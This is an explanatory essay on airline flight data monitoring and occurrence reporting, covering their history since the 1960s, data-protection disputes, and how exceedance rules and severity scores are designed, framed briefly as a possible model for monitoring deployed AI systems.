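# Routine flight data monitoring and occurrence reporting in airline safety, and their use as a model for monitoring deployed AI

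## Two ways an airline learns what goes wrong

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. In occurrence reporting, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report events that endangered a flight or could have. Large airlines do both. A large airline can go decades without a fatal accident, so it would learn very slowly from accidents alone. It needs to find the dangers in flights that ended normally.

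Flight data monitoring (FDM) has several names. American programmes call it flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, calls it flight data analysis. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)* gives ICAO's definition as a process of analysing recorded flight data to improve the safety of flight operations. The practice began at British airlines in the 1960s. It has been an ICAO standard for airline aircraft over 27 tonnes since January 2005, according to *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), a guide by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Developers of AI systems have a related problem, because they need to find the uses that went badly among a vast number of mostly uneventful ones.

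### What the aircraft records

Airliners carry a crash-protected flight recorder, the "black box", so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. US authorities began to require recorders in 1958. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a Flight Safety Foundation reprint of a report to Congress, lists the six things the early ones stored: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the times of radio transmissions. Each is a flight parameter, a measurable variable that describes the aircraft's systems, position or surroundings. Flap angle and engine thrust are also parameters. The recorder samples each parameter at a fixed rate, most of them once a second, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

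A crash-protected recorder is awkward to use for routine analysis because it typically keeps only the last 25 or 50 flying hours before writing over them. On a busy short-haul aircraft, the data from a given landing are gone within a week. Most airlines therefore use a quick access recorder (QAR), a separate unit that takes data from the same sensors and stores them on a removable medium, once a tape and now usually a memory card. Newer QARs transmit the data wirelessly after the crew has parked and shut down the engines. The FAA notes that some QARs record more than 2,000 parameters, at much higher sampling rates than the crash-protected recorder. Some airlines skip the QAR and download data from the crash-protected recorder itself, which works well enough with solid-state models but wears out the old tape ones.

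Software analyses every flight. It converts the raw binary data into knots, feet and degrees, checks for faulty sensors, and runs a set of rules over the recording. A human analyst usually looks at an individual flight only after a rule has flagged it.

An exceedance occurs when recorded values meet the conditions of one of those rules, such as too steep a bank for too long. The rules come from the limits in the aircraft's flight manual, the airline's standard procedures and general good airmanship. Typical rules detect a hard landing, a fast approach, or flaps extended above their maximum speed. An analyst has to validate an exceedance before anyone acts on it, because it may not reflect a problem. In an FAA example, an aircraft sidesteps to a parallel runway late in its approach, and the recording shows a large deviation from the first runway's radio beam even though the crew has done nothing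 abnormal.

A measurement is a value that the software stores for every flight, whether or not the aircraft passed any limit. Examples are the highest bank angle below 500 feet, the distance down the runway at touchdown, and the hardest braking. Airlines use measurements to learn what their normal flying looks like, because without that it is hard to say what counts as abnormal. Airlines used to check flight data against their rules, keep the data for a while in case a report came in, and then destroy them. The UK CAA now wants operators to keep at least a good part of the data for long-term comparison.

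Most exceedances matter because they occasionally lead to accidents. A precursor is an event that often comes before a given type of accident and is far more common than the accident. The UK CAA links heavy braking while taxiing to collisions on the ground, the point of touchdown to running off the end of the runway, and unstable approaches to crashes in which the crew flies an airworthy aircraft into the ground.

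An approach is unstable when speed, descent rate, path or configuration (chiefly the flaps and landing gear) is outside set limits at a set height. The usual remedy is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, adds power, climbs away and tries again. Go-arounds carry their own risks. In one that the UK CAA describes, routine analysis showed a gap of more than 30 seconds between selecting the flaps and raising the landing gear, and the airline added go-arounds to its next round of simulator checks. A ground proximity warning sounds in the cockpit if the aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain or sinks well below the proper path. The warning system uses the aircraft's height and how fast it is closing with the ground, and the flight recorder registers that the warning sounded.

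### What people report

Flight crew routinely report problems by sending an air safety report to their own airline's safety office. Cabin crew, engineers and ground staff have equivalent reports. The law makes some reports mandatory, so the reporter or the safety officer marks the more serious ones for the national authority. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that must be reported. They include any rejected take-off, hard landings, genuine ground proximity warnings, and approaches that the crew continued even though they were unstable by the airline's own criteria, all of which leave marks in flight data. The list also includes laser beams shone at the aircraft, unruly passengers and crew fatigue, which can't be found in the recorded parameters.

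The United States also has voluntary reporting schemes. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place, but narrowly missed the mountain and landed. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

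NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846, a little over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA was chosen to run the system because it neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. Its staff remove identifying details and send alerts to whoever might fix the problem, but they do not check whether an account is true, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*.

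Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) by agreement with the FAA and, usually, the employees' union. Employees report to their own company, again with the promise that an honest report will not normally lead to punishment. ACSF (2026), the Air Charter Safety Foundation's mid-year review of ASAP reports from business aviation, says this promise leads people to give fuller accounts, including of their own errors. It concludes that the reports help show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet be used to measure how much the risk has changed.

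### What has to happen before there is anything to read

An event is reported only if somebody notices it, and a crew that never realised it was too low cannot report it. The person who notices must then judge the event reportable. Under a voluntary scheme that decision is entirely theirs, and NASA ASRS describes its work as beginning with an incident that "someone thought worthy to report". A legal list of reportable events leaves less discretion, but many entries on the European list still depend on whether an event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft, and the people deciding are often the ones who made the mistake. Finally, they must write the report from memory, perhaps at the end of a long day. The UK CAA acknowledges a natural tendency to cover up mistakes, and values flight data partly because they quantify impressions a crew formed in the heat of the moment.

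An exceedance can be detected without any of this, provided the aircraft records the right parameter, someone has written a rule that uses it, and the airline recovers the data. In practice, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that recorders do not store everything the crew sees, that the recorded value may come from a different source than the cockpit instrument, and that the sampling may be too coarse. Some events hardly show in the data at all. EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a good-practice guide from a forum of European operators, acknowledges that when two aircraft pass too close to each other, flight data from one of them may be insufficient even to establish what happened. At least twice, UK accident investigators found that important data was missing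 from a quick access recorder (QAR) because the unit held up to 120 seconds of data in a temporary buffer before saving it.

A monitoring rule can be missing because nobody thought of it. After a serious incident to an Air France A340 taking off from Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators asked that European operators add indicators of take-off performance, including "at the very least, long take-offs". EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) cites that request as one of the reasons for tightening the agency's guidance.

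Airlines can't recover data from every flight, because cards get lost and recorders break. The capture rate, which is the share of flights whose data the airline recovered and analysed, is therefore never quite 100%. EASA now requires a capture rate of at least 80% for offshore helicopter operators, or 60% for those with fewer than 20 aircraft in scope. It wrote its helicopter conditions to match those for airliners, and they apply from December 2027.

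Reporting and flight data monitoring miss events for different reasons, which is the best argument for running both. A report depends on a few people on the day, while an exceedance depends mostly on decisions engineers and analysts made months or years earlier. The airline misses one event if a captain stays silent, but if no rule covers a kind of event, it misses that kind on every flight, and the gap won't show in the exceedance counts. Reporting also misses events systematically where crews have come to regard something as normal.

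### One approach, a week later

In this invented example, a twin-engine jet is arriving in the evening, with a tailwind, on the last of the crew's four legs. The controller asks the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway to keep their distance from the aircraft behind. The airline requires the crew to go around unless, by 1,000 feet above the runway, the aircraft has its landing flap set and is no more than 10 knots above its target speed, which is 138 knots for this landing.

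The crew passes 1,000 feet at 162 knots with the last of the flap still extending. The captain sees the speed coming down and the runway is long and dry, so the crew continues the approach. At 640 feet, about 25 seconds later, the approach meets the criteria. The touchdown is ordinary and no passenger notices anything.

The crew should report this approach under the European list. Both pilots knew they were fast, but the first officer was busy with the landing checklist at 1,000 feet, neither noted the height at which the approach settled, and the captain thinks of it as near enough stable. If neither pilot files a report, the reporting system will have no record of the approach a week later, and nobody reading reports alone could tell this flight from one that went perfectly.

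Suppose instead that the first officer files a report the next morning, and that the QAR has transmitted its data overnight. After a week the airline has this:

| | In the air safety report | In the flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 1,000 feet | "A bit fast" | 162 knots, 24 above target |
| Height at which the approach became stable | "About 800 feet" | 640 feet |
| Why the aircraft was fast | The controller's request, and the tailwind | The tailwind; nothing of the request |
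| Whether the crew considered a go-around | Yes, briefly | No trace |
| Who was flying | Names | No names; only a gatekeeper, a trusted person who is usually a pilot from the union, can link the flight to its crew |
| Other crews on the same approach | Nothing | Speed at 1,000 feet on every flight the airline captured |

The controller's request is missing from the right-hand column because FDM does not use cockpit voice recordings. According to EOFDM, flight data show at best what happened, and the reason has to come from another source. The last row is equally important. If half the arrivals on that runway are fast at 1,000 feet, the problem is probably how controllers sequence the traffic, and retraining one captain will not fix it.

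Flight data may also still be unprocessed after a week. Under upcoming European guidance, an operator can choose to process 80% of its collected flights either within 22 days or before the same aircraft has made ten more flights, according to EASA. An airline that chooses the 22-day limit and still transfers memory cards by hand could have detected no exceedance after seven days, even though the crash-protected recorder has already overwritten its data from the approach.

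Most of the hard questions start from a flight like this one. Somebody chose the limits of 10 knots and 1,000 feet. If the only check had been at 500 feet, the flight would have been recorded but not flagged as an exceedance. How do analysts choose such limits well, and how do they tell a worsening trend from noise? How many of these approaches do crews report, and which do they leave out? Who may call the captain to ask why it happened, what may an employer or a court do with the answer, and how does the lesson reach other airlines, as it failed to in 1974? Is the number of unstable approaches related to the chance of a crash, and does this monitoring make flying safer?

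The same questions apply to post-deployment monitoring of AI, the collection and analysis of evidence on how an AI system behaves in real use. Developers would need their own versions of the recorder, the rule and the report. Which of these can they build, and where does the comparison between an AI system and an aircraft fail?

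## How routine monitoring grew from British airlines of the 1960s

To certify an airliner, engineers must make assumptions about its life in service, such as how much turbulence it will meet and how hard it will land. Flight data monitoring began in the 1960s, when British researchers started recording ordinary airline flights to test these assumptions. The recordings also showed how crews handled the aircraft, and by the 1970s British Airways was routinely searching such data for flying outside set limits.

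### From wing loads to handling

Designers had recorded ordinary flights since the Second World War. Campbell's *The Evolution of Flight Data Analysis* describes an early American device, the V-g recorder, which stored an aircraft's peak accelerations and the speeds at which they occurred. These readings gave designers an idea of the loads a structure had to bear. By 1950 they also had to worry about metal fatigue, which builds up from many smaller loads, so American engineers moved to instruments that traced speed, acceleration and height continuously.

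The crash recorders that American airlines had to carry from 1958 were poorly suited to routine analysis, because reading them took too much work for any airline to do it for every flight. The recorder on a typical Boeing 707 scratched five traces into a metal foil. To read them, an investigator put the foil on a microscope table, measured distances along it and applied corrections.

In October 1962, Britain's Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Data Recording Programme (CAADRP) began taking continuous records from a small number of airliners in normal service, according to the CAADRP special events working party's *Civil aircraft airworthiness data-recording programme. Special events relating to handling and control* (1969). It used separate recorders that drew traces on paper, and by 1966 the traces covered 14 parameters. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, ran the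 programme with several airlines, the company C.I. Data Centre and the Air Registration Board, which oversaw the airworthiness of British aircraft. Staff searched the records for unusual occurrences, then tried to identify each one and its cause.

Campbell takes the programme's three aims from an official review of 1971. They were to find out how weather and daily use affected the aeroplane, how crews operated it within its capabilities, and what caused unusual events. The second aim already concerns flying more than airworthiness. The review looked back on the 1960s, so its list may be tidier than the original plan, but the early recordings were also used to study how crews flew. The working party used flights from February 1963 onwards for a report on how crews controlled their speed, *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme special events related to airspeed control* (1969).

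The original purpose remained. When authorities were certifying supersonic airliners, they required analysis of recordings from aircraft in service to check their assumptions about turbulence and system reliability.

Automatic landing needed the same kind of evidence. In the 1960s Hawker Siddeley, which built the Trident airliner, and Smiths Aviation were developing the first system to land an airliner automatically. They used recorded data to test and certify it, according to Walker's *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From*. This work was separate from CAADRP, which ran at the same time. By 1971 British European Airways (BEA) could land its Tridents automatically if the captain could see the runway from at least 100 feet. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) is about using a flight data recorder to get clearance for landings in even poorer visibility.

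Walker says the Trident was also the first commercial aircraft to carry a quick access recorder (QAR). The QAR is the most useful piece of hardware for monitoring.

### What began in 1962, 1966, 1969 and the 1970s

Accounts of British monitoring disagree about when it started because several things started. CAADRP's records begin in October 1962. Walker dates the programme from 1964, but the working party that wrote its reports is the better authority. The 1997 report to Congress that the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted also gives 1962, for a British Airways programme to validate airworthiness criteria, which was probably the airline's share of the same work. (British Airways itself dates only from 1974, when BEA merged with the long-haul airline BOAC, but histories use the name for its predecessors too.)

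The year 1966 comes from the airline's own tally of more than five million flights analysed since then, which Holtom, one of its captains, reported in *FOQA*, a 1999 talk. Holtom also said that an exceedance program had covered all the airline's pilots for 30 years, which puts its start at about 1969. The software that made British Airways the model for other airlines, the Special Event Search and Master Analysis (SESMA), followed in the 1970s.

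Larder, Powrie and Wright (1997) recount in *Helicopter Operational Monitoring Project* that British Airways developed its system within CAADRP, and that it grew from a research project into an everyday safety tool. Holtom says the airline developed SESMA in-house. In *40 years of fdm*, Cecil (2018), writing for a company that sells monitoring systems, credits the airline and the UK CAA jointly with its set of events.

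CAADRP's researchers had looked for anything odd, whereas SESMA compared each flight with a fixed list of events, about 65 by the 1990s. Later software also scored the severity of each event. The list for the Boeing 757, most of which concerned how the crew handled the aircraft, included raising the nose too quickly on take-off, banking too steeply below 100 feet and approaching too fast. By 1997 a robot arm was feeding about 100 tape cassettes a day into the readers, and the airline was analysing about 95% of its flights.

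This change of purpose made the data sensitive. Unlike a record of turbulence, a record of a steep bank near the ground may be evidence against the captain. Larder and colleagues therefore count an agreement with the pilots' union as one of the main components of the British Airways programme, alongside the recorders and the software. Managers also had to be willing to give up part of their usual disciplinary role.

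Other airlines took up the practice slowly. TAP Air Portugal was a pioneer in the early 1960s along with British Airways, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). All Nippon Airways began analysing flight data in 1974. Japan Airlines had a programme by the early 1980s and later added a cockpit printer so that pilots could check their own performance. KLM, Lufthansa and Scandinavian Airlines also had established programmes by 1997. Cecil notes that from the mid-1980s an airline without its own programmers could buy a system, though the system needed a minicomputer because the personal computers of the time were too weak.

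### Why American airlines held back

American engineers had the idea of routine monitoring early. Seawell (1968), in *Aircraft Integrated Data Systems as a Flight Operations Tool*, described a computer that searched recorded data for flights that went outside set limits, so that an airline could improve its training, procedures or the performance of individual crew members. At a conference that October, Ferrarese (1968), in *Flight Monitoring and Analysis*, proposed using such data to study pilots' competence and reduce routine FAA inspections. In the late 1960s Trans World Airlines started checking a few approach and landing parameters whenever a crash recorder came in for maintenance, but no large American movement followed for more than 20 years.

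The main reason was fear of what others would do with the data. For the 1997 report, congressional auditors interviewed the ten largest US passenger airlines and the four unions representing their pilots, all of whom wanted the question of data protection settled. They worried that the FAA or an employer would use the recordings to punish pilots, and that journalists could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain any data the government held. They also worried about discovery, the stage before a civil trial when each side must hand over relevant documents.

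Airlines faced a real danger that lawsuits would force them to disclose safety records, and two federal rulings gave them no guarantee that flight data would stay private. After a USAir crash at Charlotte in 1994, a federal court ordered the airline to give the plaintiffs internal safety documents, although it barred them from using the documents outside the case. In 1997 another federal judge let American Airlines withhold its pilots' safety reports from families suing over a crash near Cali, Colombia, but left room to reconsider if the families could show a strong enough need.

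The pilots were not to blame for the delay. John O'Brien, the safety director of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that airline managers worried much more than the union did about FAA access to the data. The union wanted monitoring, partly because the data could support its members' complaints. If pilots said that controllers were forcing them into unstable approaches, the recordings could prove it.

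Don Phillips, who covered aviation for *The Washington Post*, thought the industry was wrong to seek secrecy at all. Phillips argued that if an airline found a serious danger and kept quiet, an employee would probably leak it and the airline would look guilty. This argument answers the fear of bad publicity well, but it is weaker for an airline facing a lawsuit, where its own analysis could help the other side win damages.

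### The 1993 study and the FAA's demonstration

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit whose members include airlines, tried to break the deadlock. It held a workshop in Washington in April 1990, and the following year the FAA chose it to study flight data monitoring. Its researchers contacted 25 airlines that already had programmes and visited seven. In its 1993 report, the Foundation coined the American name for the practice, FOQA, and defined it broadly as a way to improve air traffic control, airports and aircraft design as well as crew performance.

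The Foundation based its argument on the accident rate among US airlines, which had fallen quickly for about 25 years after the Second World War and then levelled off. If traffic kept growing and the rate stayed flat, the number of crashes would rise. Investigators had already learned a great deal from wreckage, and the Foundation thought that another large improvement would need a new method. It urged the FAA to promote voluntary programmes and not to ask airlines for data until it had dealt with their fears about how others would use it.

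In February 1995 the FAA promised in a letter that it would not use FOQA data to take enforcement action against participating airlines or their employees. That July it began a demonstration project with a $5.5 million budget. The agency bought QARs for 15 Boeing 737s at each of Continental, United and US Airways, and supplied analysis software. The airlines paid for installation and staff, and each had to reach an agreement with its pilots first. Alaska Airlines, which already had a small programme, qualified for the FAA's equipment in April 1998.

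The auditors collected examples from airlines in the United States and abroad. One airline found more exceedances when its crews flew visually than when they flew on instruments, and its training managers reconsidered the balance between the two. Another found unusually high descent rates at one runway and traced them to the air traffic control procedure, which the FAA then changed. The airlines chose these examples themselves, so the examples show that monitoring can find problems but are weak evidence of how often it does.

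The promise in the letter was hard to turn into a regulation. FAA lawyers concluded that the agency could not legally agree to ignore data showing that an aircraft was unfit to fly or that a pilot lacked the required qualifications. Pilots replied that the FAA had already accepted a complete ban on using cockpit voice recordings for enforcement. The rule protecting FOQA data did not take effect until late 2001, and it made an exception for criminal or deliberate acts.

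Adoption was growing, mostly outside the United States. The 1993 study had found about 25 airlines with programmes. By 1997, about 33 non-US airlines and four American ones had them. A British study put the world total at about 70 in September 2002, with another 50 preparing to start. Different people compiled these figures, and the 1997 list may have been incomplete, but the number clearly rose quickly.

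### From a recommendation to a rule

ICAO's flight recorder specialists discussed an international requirement for flight data monitoring at a meeting in November 1998. A second meeting, in September 1999, drafted an amendment to Annex 6, ICAO's rules on operating aircraft. Most member states supported it, and the ICAO Council adopted it in 2001. From 1 January 2002, the amendment recommended monitoring for aircraft with a certified take-off weight above 20 tonnes. A standard requiring monitoring for aircraft above 27 tonnes took effect on 1 January 2005. A standard carries more force than a recommendation because a state that does not comply must formally notify ICAO.

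Michel Béland, an ICAO technical officer, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the main aim was for airlines to notice bad trends and correct them before an accident. Many operators of large jets were already doing so with good results, including lower fuel use. That made the rule easier to accept, because the biggest airlines already had or were building what it required. The weight limit was a compromise to spare operators of smaller aircraft the cost. Costs had also fallen. Holtom pointed out in 1999 that an ordinary desktop computer could now replay the data and that modern aircraft seldom needed expensive rewiring.

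Supporters also cited an insurer's comparison in which airlines with long-running programmes had lower accident rates. Those airlines may have been safer for other reasons, so the comparison was weak evidence for making programmes mandatory. A stronger reason was that not all airlines had adopted them voluntarily. Stuart Matthews, the Foundation's president, said in 2004 that many smaller airlines still had no programme and that a considerable number of American ones would probably never start one unless required to.

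ICAO's standard also dealt with the objection that had held back the Americans, by requiring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. A state that followed the standard would therefore introduce these protections together with the duty to monitor. European regulators adopted a matching requirement in June 2004, to take effect on the same day as ICAO's.

The United States kept its programmes voluntary. American law protected safety information that airlines submitted voluntarily, so a mandate might have removed that protection. Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United, feared that a mandate would force the government to use the data for enforcement, and that pilots would start to "manage the disc" instead of the flight. Matthews wanted a mandate but agreed that Congress or the FAA would have to change the protections first, which Denmark had shown was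 possible. By June 2004 the FAA had approved 14 programmes, one of them inactive, and another 12 airlines planned to start one.

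## Writing the rules that pick out unusual flights

An airline that monitors its flights has to tell the software what to look for. EOFDM's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022) lists 88 precursors that airlines could write rules for, grouped under four types of accident: running off a runway, losing control in flight, flying into terrain and colliding in mid-air.

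EOFDM does not expect any airline to use them all. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) recommends starting with a few broad rules, such as one that detects an aircraft moving too fast for the length of runway it has left. A broad rule should find most of the dangerous landings, but analysts then have to sort them by cause. A narrow rule, such as one for excessive speed over the start of the runway, points to a cause straight away. But an airline that used only narrow rules would miss problems it had not foreseen.

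### From the aircraft to usable numbers

Recovering the data is mostly logistics. Until wireless recorders came along, someone had to remove each tape or disk before it filled up, have it read, keep it for a while in case of questions, then wipe it and send it back to an aircraft. One airline that Campbell describes handled an average of 124 tapes or disks a day from its 168 international aircraft. Data losses do the most harm when they follow a pattern. For example, if data are hard to retrieve in one region, the airline will know least about the airports there.

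The next step is decoding. Recorders typically store each value as a 12-bit binary number, which allows 4,096 different values. To decode them, the software needs a document called the data frame layout, which specifies where each parameter is stored and how to convert it. For example, if a layout gave airspeed in quarter-knot steps, a stored value of 552 would mean 138 knots.

Layouts are often unclear. "Flap position" may mean the position of the lever or of the flaps themselves, and a zero in the air/ground parameter means "airborne" on some aircraft and "on the ground" on others. Two aircraft of the same model can have different layouts, so EOFDM advises testing every rule on each layout in the fleet.

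Software can then reject values that are physically impossible, or that change more between two samples than an aircraft's motion could explain. Plausible errors are harder to find. Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department (2025), in *CAD 739 Flight Data Monitoring*, warns that an accelerometer sometimes sticks and reads 1.3 g on a parked aircraft instead of 1.0 g. On some aircraft, a unit between the sensor and the recorder smooths out rapid changes in acceleration, which removes the peaks that would reveal a heavy landing.

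Analysts find some of these errors by comparing physically related parameters. In a steady level turn, the load on the aircraft in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or 1.15 g at 30 degrees. If the recording shows 1.5 g in such a turn at 30 degrees, the recorded bank angle, the recorded load, or both are wrong.

Even a steady, valid-looking value can be false. Campbell's *Flight Data Analysis* describes an in-flight engine shutdown on an Airbus A330. The cockpit display warned of low oil pressure in engine 1, but the QAR recorded "Not Low Pressure" for that engine. The discrepancy came from a mismatch between the software in the aircraft's warning computer and in the engine's controller. A rule that relied on the recorded parameter would not have flagged the oil pressure on that flight.

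### One rule, written out

Each rule needs a search window, the part of the flight where it applies. The window saves computing time and prevents absurd results. Airbus, for instance, recommends taxiing an A320 at less than 10 knots in turns of more than 90 degrees. The rule has to look for a 90-degree change of heading within a short time, because almost every aircraft turns that far over a whole taxi route.

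Most software first divides the recording into phases such as taxi, take-off and approach, and any mistake in this step affects the rules applied afterwards. If the software recognises a flight only once the aircraft is airborne, a rule for rejected take-offs may never detect one.

The trigger logic is the set of conditions that defines an exceedance. Holtom gives British Airways' limit for being too high on the final approach as 1.5 dots "fly-down" for 3 seconds when less than 600 feet above the airfield. The dots are marks on the cockpit indicator that shows the aircraft's position relative to the glidepath, a radio beam that leads down to the runway, usually at about three degrees. Each dot is worth roughly a third of a degree, and "fly-down" means that the aircraft is above the beam.

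The code below is one way to write that rule. The 200-foot lower limit and the check on the signal are additions.

```
SEARCH WINDOW
  begin when height above airfield drops below 600 ft
  end   when height above airfield drops below 200 ft
  skip the flight if there is no valid glidepath signal

TRIGGER LOGIC
  start = none
  for each sample in the window:
      if aircraft is 1.5 dots or more above the glidepath:
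          if start is none:
              start = time of this sample
          if time of this sample - start >= 3 seconds:
              record an exceedance
              save speed, height, descent rate, flap and thrust
              stop
      else:
          start = none
```

Suppose an aircraft drifts above the beam and comes back. Sampled once a second, its deviation in dots is 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. Small changes to the rule or the recorder decide whether the airline ever hears of it:

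| Version of the rule | Result for this approach |
|---|---|
| As written, one sample a second | Exceedance: 1.5 dots or more for 4 seconds |
| 5 seconds instead of 3 | Nothing |
| 1.7 dots instead of 1.5 | Nothing: the deviation lasts only 2 seconds |
| 1 dot instead of 1.5 | Exceedance, and probably many more on other flights |
| One sample every 2 seconds | Exceedance or nothing, depending on which seconds the recorder sampled |
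| One sample every 4 seconds | Exceedance for only one of the four possible sets of samples |

EOFDM calls the 3-second condition a confirmation time. It stops a single faulty reading from producing an exceedance, but it also misses real deviations that are very short. It suits a slow drift off the glidepath but not a hard landing, where the peak lasts a fraction of a second. Because that peak is so short, modern aircraft record vertical acceleration up to 16 times a second.

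The window's lower limit also matters, because glidepath readings can be unreliable near the ground. Data4Safety, a European programme coordinated by EASA, pools flight data and other safety data from many organisations. Its *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) reports that below about 200 feet the glidepath reading often swings away even on a good approach. At runways without the radio beam, the recorded values can be random. Data4Safety therefore stops checking the glidepath at 500 feet, and most of the British Airways window lies below that height. An airline that knows its own aircraft and airports can reasonably check lower, and Data4Safety suggests 200 feet as a possible limit.

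### Twelve criteria for one kind of event

An unstable approach is harder to define than a deviation from the glidepath, because it combines several things that can go wrong. Data4Safety's rule checks 12 criteria in parallel below 1,000 feet, including high and low airspeed, fast descent, low thrust, late flaps or landing gear, and ground proximity warnings. Most have two thresholds, one stricter than the other. An approach counts as unstable if it meets at least three criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or at least one below 500 feet.

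Whether the invented evening approach from earlier counts as unstable depends on the definition. It was unstable by the airline's own rule, because the crew passed 1,000 feet at 24 knots above target speed while the last of the flap was still extending. Under Data4Safety's rule, it would probably meet two criteria, high airspeed and late flap extension, both above 500 feet, and so would not count. If the engines had also been close to idle for ten seconds, it would have met a third criterion, low thrust, and would have counted.

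Data4Safety tested its rule on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. Its first descent-rate limit, 1,000 feet per minute for 3 seconds, produced many false triggers, so the programme settled on 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds. A single thrust limit for all aircraft also worked poorly, so the final rule triggers when thrust stays in the lowest 1% of readings for that combination of aircraft and engine for 10 seconds. This adapts well to different engines, but it measures whether thrust is unusual, not whether it is unsafe. If most crews flew a type with too little thrust, the limit would drop too.

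Missing parameters also shift the limits. The airspeed criterion compares the aircraft's speed with a reference speed that depends on its weight and flap setting. Some aircraft do not record the reference speed reliably, but analysts can estimate it from landing charts. In Data4Safety's example chart, a 65-tonne aircraft has a reference speed of 141 knots with flaps at 40 degrees and 148 knots with flaps at 30. If the flap setting is missing too, and the software assumes 40 degrees when the crew used 30, the "20 knots too fast" criterion will trigger when the aircraft is only 13 knots too fast.

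### Scoring how serious an exceedance is

Rules usually have several thresholds, so that analysts can deal with the worst cases first. If an airline requires the aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet, the Hong Kong regulator suggests thresholds at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet. The thresholds also determine how early a warning comes. EOFDM gives the example of an aircraft whose manufacturer sets a hard-landing limit of 2.1 g. Thresholds above 2.1 g pick out only landings after which engineers must inspect the aircraft, so an airline needs lower ones to see how close crews are coming to the limit.

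British Airways went further and calculated a severity index for every exceedance. Zero meant no risk to normal operation and 100 meant imminent jeopardy, though scores could exceed 100. The airline set the scale by scoring the start of a hard ground proximity warning as 100 on any aircraft type. For flying below the glidepath, the formula accounted for the size of the deviation and the height above the ground.

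The formulas came from a panel that included managers, senior captains, pilots' representatives, several kinds of engineer and staff from the UK CAA. British Airways used a technique called Optimal Decision Maker, developed for the European Space Agency, to combine their judgements. It constructs a single hypothetical expert from the panel, weighting each member's perspective by its importance. The airline did this separately for each event and each aircraft type.

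The Hong Kong regulator suggests a rougher version, which uses rules of thumb to compare the risk of other events with that of a ground proximity warning. For example, a 50-degree bank at 400 feet might carry the same risk as the warning, and a 30-degree bank at 5,000 feet a tenth of that risk.

Holtom thought severity-weighted trends reflected safety more accurately than plain counts, and that reducing severity mattered more than reducing the number of events. Weighting by severity is sensible because most exceedances are minor, but the result then depends heavily on the weights. EOFDM gives an example month with 30 exceedances at the lowest level, 15 at the middle level and 2 at the highest. An invented following month might have 20, 10 and 5. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the score falls from 66 to 55 and safety seems to have improved, but with weights of 1, 5 and 25, it rises from 155 to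 195 and safety seems to have got worse.

### A red landing in Dubai and an amber one in New Delhi

A severity score also leaves out everything its formula does not use. EOFDM gives the example of a long-landing rule that measures only how far past the start of the runway the aircraft touched down. The event is yellow beyond 750 metres, amber beyond 900 and red beyond 1,050.

One aircraft triggered a red event when it landed at Dubai. It had touched down about 1,060 metres along a 4,315-metre runway, which left about 3,255 metres to stop. It was in no danger of running off the end, because the runway was dry, its speed was right and it had a 10-knot headwind.

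Another aircraft touched down 1,033 metres along a runway at New Delhi, only 27 metres less than the Dubai figure, and triggered an amber event. It had 1,937 metres left, which is normally plenty on a dry runway, but it was close to its maximum landing weight, 4 knots fast, and had an 11-knot tailwind. With automatic braking on its low setting, the calculated landing distance left a margin of 215 metres. With the usual safety factor added, that distance was longer than the runway. The aircraft floated further before touchdown than the calculation assumed, which used up the 215 metres, and the crew had to brake manually.

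There had been rain showers in the area that day. EOFDM calculates that with 3 millimetres of water on the runway, even the medium automatic setting would not have stopped the aircraft in time.

An analyst who worked through the red events first might never have reached the more dangerous landing, at New Delhi. The UK CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project Part 1* recommends that operators measure the runway remaining as well as the touchdown point. That change alone would have ranked New Delhi above Dubai, but it would not have accounted for the water, the weight or the tailwind. EOFDM therefore holds that software can calculate severity, but people have to judge risk from all the available evidence.

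### Testing a rule and discarding false triggers

EOFDM recommends testing a new rule first on flights where the airline already knows from reports that the event happened. This shows how many real events the rule misses. The next test uses an ordinary week or month of flights and shows how many false triggers the analysts would have to handle. If the event is rare, the analysts can temporarily lower the limit, check that the logic works on milder cases, and then restore the original limit.

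Rules that come with commercial software need the same treatment, because no authority certifies the software. A ready-made rule for "take-off distance" might start measuring when the aircraft lines up with the runway or when the crew sets take-off power, and the airline has to find out which. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists typical events that operators can use as a starting point and develop with limits for their own aircraft.

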